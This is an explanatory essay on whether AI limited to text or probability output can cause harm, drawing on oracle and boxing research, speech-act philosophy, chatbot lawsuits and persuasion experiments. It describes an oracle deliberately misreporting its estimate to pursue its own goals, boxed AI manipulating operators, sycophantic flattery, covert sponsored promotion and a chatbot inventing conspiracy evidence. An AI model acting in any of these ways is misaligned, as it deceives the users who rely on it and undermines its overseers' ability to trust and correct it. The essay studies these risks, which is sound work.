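# Can an AI That Only Outputs Words or Beliefs Cause Harm?

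## What it means for an AI to have no actions except its output

An output-only AI can affect the outside world only through what it displays, such as a sentence, a number or a probability. It cannot move a robot arm, spend money, send email or run programs on other people's machines. Such systems seem to offer the knowledge of a powerful machine without the danger of one that acts, so researchers who worry about very capable AI have discussed them for more than two decades.

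If an AI has no actions except its output, any harm it causes has to come through that output, the one channel its builders leave open on purpose. It has no body with which to hurt anyone directly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, asks about shutting the system in a box and dealing with it only by text message: "then we would be safe, surely?" The idea has some merit, because crude barriers work well against a system without a body. In the companion paper's example, a clever program might hack an elaborate electronic lock, but it cannot kick down a wall.

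### Agents, boxes and oracles

An agent is a system that chooses among options to bring about outcomes it favours. A chess program is a simple example because it compares moves and picks the ones that lead towards a win. An output channel is any route by which what a system produces reaches a person, a machine or the wider world, such as a screen or a cable to another computer.

Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through one chosen output channel. The builders might put the computer in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), give it no moving parts and bury it in concrete. An oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. The philosopher Bostrom suggested the name, and he gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle with superhuman ability. A tool AI computes and displays information or suggested plans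 and leaves every decision to a person, though people disagree about whether this is as safe as it sounds.

Bostrom compares the oracle with two other types of AI, the genie and the sovereign, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues its objectives in the world on its own. In his account, each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ mainly in how people keep control of them.

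An "oracle" is an AI built to answer questions, and "boxing" means confining an AI. Writers often assume the two together, as Arbital's *Oracle* notes, but either can exist without the other. A question-answering program on an open network is an unboxed oracle, and engineers could box a system built to pursue any sort of goal.

### One answer, from the query to the world

LawZero is a nonprofit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safer AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), its non-technical overview, describes questions that the laboratory would like a machine to answer, such as whether a certain drug will effectively treat a certain lung disease. Suppose a doctor asks an oracle that question.

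The doctor types the query and attaches some trial data, which sends information into the machine. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* points out that an oracle needs an input channel and an output channel, so it is never causally isolated, though people sometimes speak of a boxed oracle as if it were. The machine then runs a computation, which so far has little effect outside it beyond using some electricity and giving off heat. The computation ends with a probability of 0.9 that the drug works.

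Something still has to release that number. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which ordinary program code does this. Before passing an answer to the user, the code obtains estimates of how likely specified harms would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. If release would multiply the odds of harm by more than a preset factor, the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the number. The check covers candidate actions in general, and the paper explicitly includes "the action of deploying an answer to a query" among them. So even though the system only estimates probabilities, its design treats showing an estimate to a user as an action that can cause harm.

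In this case the check passes and the screen shows 0.9. The doctor believes the number and prescribes a tablet, which the patient takes.

Suppose a programmer at the hospital replaces the doctor with a machine that dispenses drugs whenever the oracle's output is above 0.85. The query, the computation and the output of 0.9 are the same as before, yet most people would now say that the system is giving out drugs. "Output" and "action" name different points on one causal chain, and where output becomes action depends on what someone has connected to the system as well as on the system itself. An inspector who examined only the oracle, including all of its code, could not tell whether its output went to a doctor or a machine.

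The doctor can prevent harm by declining to act on the AI's output. How much protection this gives depends on how often the doctor would disagree with the output, and on whether the doctor has an independent way of telling when it is wrong.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

If whether an output counts as an action depends on what the AI is connected to, it helps to describe more precisely what a restriction takes away. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

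A system's affordances are the things it can do. A weighing scale can only display a weight. A chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. The overview's other example is a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. Suppose half of a set of medical scans show a tumour and the program cannot tell which half. Under log likelihood, the usual training score, the best probability of a tumour it can give for each scan is 0.5, the true frequency. If the engineers count every tumour scan double, the best-scoring probability rises to two thirds. The program now leans towards "tumour" because of the scoring, although the evidence is the same.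 A doctor might want that lean, and nobody need fear it, which is a good reason to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and to say that this classifier has very little of it.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, by learning, remembering and reasoning. More of it allows finer and better-aimed choices.

Confining a system to its output reduces its affordances but doesn't eliminate them, and it leaves the system's goal-directedness and intelligence unchanged. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a system with no affordances cannot affect the world, however intelligent and goal-directed it may be. This is surely right, but such a system also could not show anyone an answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, as an example of zero affordances.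 That fits only the most complete form of the condition. Many people who have it can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. He could communicate this way only because the assistant was there to interpret his blinks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, similarly keeps some affordances because its human operators interact with it. Internet access would greatly increase these affordances, and they warn against thinking of it as a narrow outlet, since the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely.

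Both the width of an AI's output channel and the AI's freedom to choose what to output matter. A scale and an oracle might both have a three-digit display. The load determines the digits on the scale, but a goal-directed oracle could show whichever digits served its goal. Bengio and colleagues rely on this difference when they describe the affordances of their Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, as minimal, because its training is meant to leave it no freedom over which probability to report. Confining an AI to a box does not remove that freedom.

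Limiting an AI to answering questions may not keep it from having goals, though many people have thought it would. Bostrom leaves both possibilities open, according to Grace's summary: an oracle might be a tool without goals, or it might be a rational agent that can act only by answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes at length, argued that an oracle would have goals regardless. To give superintelligent answers, it must decide what to investigate and how to think, and must pick the right answer out of an enormous number of wrong ones, which already takes a powerful process of optimisation. This is a good reason to think that answering takes substantial work, but it doesn't quite establish that the machine would have preferences about the world. A calculator also finds one right answer among countless wrong ones, and it has no stake in what anybody does with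 the result. Whether a system that must plan its own inquiries can also lack such a stake is an open question. The answer depends on how the system is trained and designed, so nobody can settle it by looking at the output channel.

### Harm by design, by mistake and by misuse

The 0.9 on the doctor's screen could do damage in several ways, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

The system might cause the harm deliberately. Suppose the drug is worthless and the system's own best estimate is 0.2, but it displays 0.9 because wide use of the drug would further one of its goals. To do this, the system must pursue goals and be intelligent enough to foresee what the doctor will do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concentrate on harms of this type that are too difficult to cause by chance. To cause them, a system would need to make many false statements that fit together across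 many queries, or a few very large ones.

The system might be wrong. If it honestly reports 0.9 from thin trial data and the drug fails, its lack of a motive doesn't help the patient. The 2026 paper calls a predictor honest if the data and its starting assumptions determine its answer, and the answer's effects play no part. An honest predictor can still be badly mistaken when the data are poor or the computing time is short.

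A user may also put a true answer to bad use. The 2025 paper gives the examples of designing biological weapons and writing propaganda tailored to sway an election. Bostrom also pointed out that someone may misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle considers the consequences of answering, and whether it cares about them as the questioner does, so that it would give a warning. If it does not, even a well-meaning person may act on a correct answer and run into a side effect that neither the question nor the answer mentioned.

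The formal safety argument of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues covers only the first of these, harm that arises from goals inside the predictor. They exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Restricting an AI to output also helps mainly with the first kind of harm, because it leaves a scheming system fewer ways to pursue its goals. The restriction does not make a sincere estimate more accurate, and it does not stop a person with access from misusing a true answer unless the builders also limit what the system can output or who may use it.

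### The verdict of 2012

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether people could safely control and use an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They examined the available methods of control one at a time and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Most later discussion of oracles goes back to this paper.

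The companion paper gives reasons to think an oracle could be dangerous and reasons to think it could be safe. The dangers include the oracle persuading the people who question it and designing technology with hidden flaws. Even without any trickery, the economy might come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. On safety, the paper argues that builders have much less to specify for an oracle than for an autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, and would call different machines safe, but they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This argument seems right, but an oracle that every faction would call safe would also serve any of them, so making the builders' task easier does not reduce the risk of misuse.

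The companion paper also makes a stronger claim than the longer one, calling oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That is hard to dispute when the system is the same, since it could do anything with text and a robot factory that it could do with text alone. The comparison is less certain if people behave differently depending on the design. Bostrom's later book, in Grace's summary, warns that the safety ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns is less obvious than it looks, partly because some of these designs depend so much on one person. People may also trust a machine more when it is in a box.

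Two stronger claims compete with this verdict, and both need testing. The first is that restricting an AI makes it safe. LessWrong's *AI boxing* describes the strongest form of this common proposal, that a physically isolated AI will be harmless even if its goals are hostile to people. The second is that restricting an AI makes it useless. Arbital's *Boxed AI* says the central difficulty is finding a channel that cannot be used to manipulate the operators but still carries information important enough to change large events. Its example is a box that reports only whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. People could perhaps get this information safely, but the entry's author knew of no way to save the world with it.

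## When saying something counts as doing something

Saying something can be a way of doing something, as the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), based on his 1955 Harvard lectures. People often contrast talking with doing, and the hope that an AI confined to words will be harmless relies on that contrast. Austin began with sentences like "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." A man who says this to a willing partner is making a bet, not describing one. "I promise" and wedding vows work the same way. Philosophers call these speech acts, meaning things people do in or by saying something. Austin came to think that plain statements of fact are speech acts too, because stating something is also an act, and one that a speaker may or may not have the right to perform.

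### One sentence about a bridge

Austin distinguishes three acts that usually happen together. The locutionary act is saying words that have a meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asserting, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or frightening someone.

Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge after a flood and tells the mayor, "The bridge is safe." Her locutionary act is to utter a sentence about the bridge. Her illocutionary act is to assert that it will bear its traffic. Because the mayor hired her to find out, she also certifies that the bridge is safe and is responsible if she is wrong. Her perlocutionary act is to persuade the mayor, who reopens the road. If the mayor distrusts her and keeps the road shut, she has still asserted and certified that the bridge is safe, but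 she has not persuaded him.

Now suppose the mayor asks a chatbot that has no inspection report, and the screen shows the same four words. The mayor may believe them and reopen the road, so the effects can be the same as before. But it is much less clear that the chatbot has asserted anything, and some philosophers doubt that it has even said anything. Austin remarked that a monkey that makes a noise exactly like "go" has not uttered the word.

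*The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper about language models that state falsehoods with confidence, discusses a very similar case, in which a model with no access to a calendar outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM." According to the paper, the model performs all three acts by producing the utterance, making an assertion that claims knowledge, and inducing the user to rely on that claim. The paper criticizes the model's assertion as unjustified and attributes the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. This training can reward an agreeable answer whether or not it is true.

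### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Many philosophers would reject the middle step of that analysis because they think an assertion needs a speaker who intends to communicate. Fintan Mallory points out that, on widely accepted theories of meaning, a chatbot's output should be meaningless, since the chatbot has no communicative intentions and does not follow linguistic conventions. Yet people learn things from chatbots, and Mallory thinks it may sometimes be more rational to trust one than to trust a person. He reconciles these observations by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. The output is literally meaningless, but it has a meaning within the pretence that somebody is speaking. Pretence can convey real information. Someone who says that a town lies in the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but a listener can still use the description to find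 the town on a map.

A defender of chatbot assertion might reply that people often perform speech acts without the proper intentions. Austin held, for example, that a promise made in bad faith is still a promise. But an insincere promiser lacks only the intention to keep her word. She still intends her hearer to take her as promising, and a sceptic can say that a chatbot lacks even that intention.

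*AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion instead of relying on intention. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. The sanction requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice whose norms people enforce on one another. A model trained only to continue text fails the descriptive requirement, because the function of its outputs is to be likely continuations, which may be fiction as easily as fact. Further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping answers faithful to a source), may give the outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even these models fail the sanction requirement.

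In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, MIT professor Deb Roy (2026) argues that legal penalties and loss of reputation presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say" (quoted in MIT News). The engineer can lose her licence, but nothing obviously gets worse for the chatbot when the mayor closes the chat window. Users do abandon a chatbot that misleads them, and its developers retrain it. Both look a little like punishment, but Roy's argument gives a reason to think that they are not.

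If Roy is right, an AI with a lasting identity and interests of its own would come closer to being able to assert things. Safety researchers worry about those same features. LawZero's proposed predictor is designed to have no stake in what happens after it answers, so on Roy's account it would be unable to assert anything.

On the most permissive view, a chatbot's replies count as assertions simply because people ask it questions, act on the replies and complain when they are false. But people also rely on thermometers and complain about broken ones, and nobody thinks that a thermometer asserts the temperature. Unlike with a thermometer, a user can challenge a chatbot's answer and get a defence or a retraction. That difference seems real, though it is hard to say how much it matters, and some philosophers have proposed a halfway category of "proto-assertion" to cover it.

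Other speech acts require more of the speaker than assertion does. If the bridge fell and the mayor told the chatbot, its reply would probably include an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot Apologies* that a speaker needs linguistic agency to make a morally serious apology at all, and moral agency for it to matter. They conclude that a chatbot's apologies are empty.

Even if a chatbot cannot make assertions of its own, people may still use it to make assertions on their behalf, which Butlin and Viebahn call proxy assertion. If the town puts the chatbot on its website to answer questions about road closures, the town has told its residents that the bridge is safe. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible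 for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline compensate the passenger.

### Effects that need no speaker

If the sceptics are right and the chatbot has asserted nothing, the mayor still reopens the road and the bridge still gives way under the next lorry. Austin recognised that speakers often produce effects they did not intend, and such effects don't need a speaker. If the wind blows down a "Bridge closed" sign, drivers will wrongly conclude that the bridge is open. The harm requires only that someone act on the words or the missing sign. Mallory's make-believe theory, among the most deflationary accounts of what chatbots do, is partly an attempt to explain how people get knowledge from them, and people can pick up errors in the same way. Experiments have to measure how strongly text influences people, but that influence does not depend on whether the text is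 an assertion. Nor does a published forecast's ability to help bring about what it predicts.

If chatbots don't assert things, people may have even more reason to worry. The mayor has good reason to rely on the engineer, partly because her licence and her fear of a lawsuit make her careful. The chatbot produces the same sentence without these safeguards, so a mayor who trusts it as he would an accountable person is taking a larger risk than he thinks.

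Whether an AI can make assertions affects whether it can lie, because most definitions treat a lie as an assertion. But an oracle that displays 0.9 when its own estimate is 0.2 would mislead a doctor just as badly whether or not this counts as a lie. For safety, it matters more whether the displayed number matches the system's estimate, and researchers can study that without settling what an assertion is.

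### Harm in the saying itself

Persuasion causes harm through what hearers come to believe and do. But some speech acts immediately change a person's rights or duties. When a sergeant gives a soldier a lawful order, the soldier has a new duty, even if he then disobeys.

In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton built an account of harmful speech on the idea that saying something can be doing something. One of her examples is a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacting the words "Blacks are not permitted to vote." The enactment ranked Black people as inferior, took away their right to vote and made discrimination against them legitimate. It may well have encouraged racism too, but its effect on opinions was not the main harm. Langton calls this subordinating speech. She argued that pornography might subordinate women in the same sense, and critics have often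 replied that pornographers lack the necessary authority. Both sides accept that speech must have authority behind it to subordinate in this sense. A man who says the same words in a bar has said something racist, but he hasn't taken away anyone's right to vote.

A chatbot has no authority of its own. If it displays the words "Evacuate the building," people may run for the exits, but they are not obeying an order, because they owe the chatbot no obedience. Austin imagined a stranger who walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle on its bow and names it the *Mr Stalin*. The ship does not get that name, because nobody appointed him to name it.

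Institutions can make such appointments, though. Suppose a welfare office adopts a rule that a claimant's payments stop on the day its system displays "ineligible." The display then ends the payments, whether or not anyone believes it. We can say that the system ruled on the claim or that the office ruled through the system, but the claimant loses the payments either way. An AI that only answered questions now decides cases, although the engineers have changed neither the wiring nor the code. The written rule does what the dispensing machine did at the hospital, and inspecting the computers would not reveal it.

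This kind of harm can happen even when the AI is neither scheming nor mistaken. The remedy is for people to keep the authority to decide and to exercise it themselves. An official who approves every "ineligible" without reading the file isn't exercising that authority.

Defamation falls somewhere between an order and an attempt at persuasion. Someone defames a company by communicating a false statement about it that damages its reputation. A reputation is what other people think, so the damage is an effect on hearers. But the law treats the publication itself as the wrong and holds the publisher responsible, which is awkward when a machine composed the statement.

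### Chatbots in court

Judges have had to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, a product or a company's conduct. The label matters greatly in the United States because the First Amendment limits the power of government, including the courts, to penalise speech. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, and under strict liability the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

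*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had talked at length with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

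The arguments followed the philosophical dispute surprisingly closely. According to the National Constitution Center, Garcia argued that speech needs a speaker who means to convey a message and that language models have no intentions in the human sense. She relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court protected flag burning. Character Technologies answered that its characters' words were "pure speech," so the court did not need to look for an intention. That seems a fair reading of the precedent, since judges ask about a flag-burner's intention to tell a protest from an ordinary fire, and words seldom raise that difficulty. The companies also invoked the users' right to receive the output, which shifts the focus from the speaker to the audience. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported protection on broader grounds, arguing that a chatbot's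 output can reflect the expressive choices of the people who make and use it, and that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage," but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it, the Free Speech Center reported. The companies had compared their chatbots to video game characters, whose dialogue the First Amendment protects. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the comparison did not persuade her because people speak to players through those characters, and it was unclear that anyone speaks through a chatbot in the same way.

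The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this part of the order "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong." He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court can only sensibly ask whose speech they are. Goldman is using "speech" for the words, which Austin would call a locution, while Garcia was using it for an act that somebody performs, an illocution, which she says is missing here. Asking whose speech it is seems more useful for a court, because the answer can be a company.

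Conway also treated the app as a product, but only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The missing age check was one such defect. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction is easier to defend for an age check, which a company could add without changing what the chatbot says. It fails when the alleged defect is a trained tendency to agree with a distressed user, because then the defect is what the chatbot says.

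The court also let the negligence claim proceed, because the companies had released something with a foreseeable risk that they could control. Negligence depends on what effects a careful company would have foreseen, and the duty of care falls on people, so Garcia did not have to show that the chatbot had asserted, ordered or intended anything.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle that case before the court resolved the speech question. The court dismissed the suit that month and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

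*Raine v. OpenAI* is a harder case for the product theory. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they alleged ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him towards his death, and that they claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines say ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a standard test for defects described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

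In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). These complaints concern what the chatbot said, so Conway's line between an app and its expressions would not settle them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families were still fighting in San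 Francisco, and whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible was still unsettled.

A Florida federal court may address the speech question sooner. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She answered in October 2026 that the company cannot use the First Amendment as a shield.

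A German court has gone further in a defamation case. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, and issued a preliminary injunction against repeating them, according to PPC Land. UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains that Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the names of two publishers, and people who did so got a summary that wrongly linked the publishers to scams. The error came from confusing the publishers with other companies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court attributed the summary to Google but denied it free speech protection because an algorithm had produced it. Denying that protection may have made little difference to the result, since German law gives little protection to proven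 falsehoods, whoever states them. Google said it would appeal.

The Munich publishers wanted the statements to stop, and a German court can order that without finding anyone at fault. American plaintiffs who seek damages for defamation usually have to prove fault, normally by showing that a human publisher was negligent or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is a problem for Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company suing Google over false AI-generated claims, because, as PPC Land notes, no human decided to write them. A jury could instead judge whether people at Google responded carelessly once they knew about the error, without deciding what, if anything, the software had meant. Google says it acted quickly to fix the error, yet a search in November 2025 still returned an allegation against Wolf River.

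## How much text alone changes what people believe and do

A ten-minute text conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions by about ten points on a hundred-point scale, at least for a while. In the standard experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, exchange messages with an AI told to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

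### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points further than the control condition, and the average across all conditions was 9.4 points. Chatting with GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

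The researchers also looked for what makes a model more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve candidate replies would shift the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Telling the models about the person they were talking to never added more than a point, though this is what many people fear most.

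The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. This is only mildly reassuring, because if false claims work about as well as true ones, training that rewards only persuasion does not push a model to be accurate.

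Policy opinions may be easier to change than a choice between candidates voters already know. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI models could shift candidate preferences among about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their national elections in 2024 and 2025. They randomly assigned each person to a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a hundred-point scale, while the shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to ten. Even the American effect was larger than the researchers would have expected from a video advertisement. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions,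 even when they were instructed to be truthful.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control condition did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

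The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and sent them at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. Readers were about as likely to think the other party had lied or made things up when few of its claims were false as when many were.

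### False beliefs, in both directions

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In its two studies, 2,190 American believers described a theory and their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These results challenged the view, once held by many psychologists, that evidence is almost useless against conspiracy theories because believers hold them to satisfy needs such as a wish for certainty or control.

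The finding has held up well. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, found that the effect survived most changes to the conversations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* extended the method to days-old theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as it weakens it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary version, with safeguards,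 had almost the same effects. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and became 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk barely changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. In the first two experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, and the participant who feared the aircraft ended at 10%. But these people heard the correction immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception, and someone misled outside a study may never hear one.

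### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion does no harm until somebody acts on it, and there is much less evidence about actions than about opinions. The best evidence comes from petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which models encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as having signed only if they visited a separate website and gave their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that had a non-political chat in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second.

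The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Most of the change in behaviour came from people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots seem to have prompted them to do something they already partly wanted to do. The many experiments that measure only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to which systems can get people to act.

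Chatbots can raise money too. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot told to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did. Merely showing the sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, so the chatbot's words made the difference. Adding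 a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the figure only to 55.5%. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and very few people could tell which books it had favoured.

These are all small acts. Signing takes a minute, and the readers weren't paying for their books. When offered a dollar instead of the book, most took the dollar, whichever way they had chosen it. Lin and colleagues measured preferences and voting intentions, not actual votes, and none of these experiments tracked a health decision such as whether to get vaccinated. So there is good evidence that a chatbot can get people to do something small immediately after a conversation, but very little about decisions that demand more of people and that they have time to reconsider.

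Researchers have gone back to some of the participants later, with mixed results.

| What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Preference between candidates (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | About a third of the effect |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | Two months | No significant fading |
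| Opinions on British policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Five to ten months | 1.9 points out of 12.9 |
| Gifts to Save the Children (same study) | About four and a half months | No detectable effect on a new gift |

The conspiracy result stands out because the effect lasted. Perhaps people retain an answer to their own reasons for believing a factual claim more easily than a general case for a policy. On other topics, the effect of one conversation seems to fade over months, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add up. But text can cause harm without changing someone's mind for long. A person who signs a contract or releases a file while persuaded can't undo it by changing their mind later.

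### Harm from agreement

In all these experiments, someone told the AI to persuade. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can do harm without any such instruction. Training on human ratings encourages it because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so it can arise without anyone intending it or the model planning it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how flattering AI advice affects people who ask about quarrels. They found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering advice became less willing to repair the conflict than those who received franker advice. One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Yet participants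 trusted the flattering model more, thought its answers were better and were more inclined to use it again.

The experiments measured people's willingness to make peace, not whether they later apologised. Still, because people prefer flattery, a company that judges its chatbot by ratings and return visits will see the harmful version as an improvement. People in the conspiracy experiments may have had a similar preference. They rated the AI that argued for a theory they half believed as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and in the first experiment it also raised their trust in AI more.

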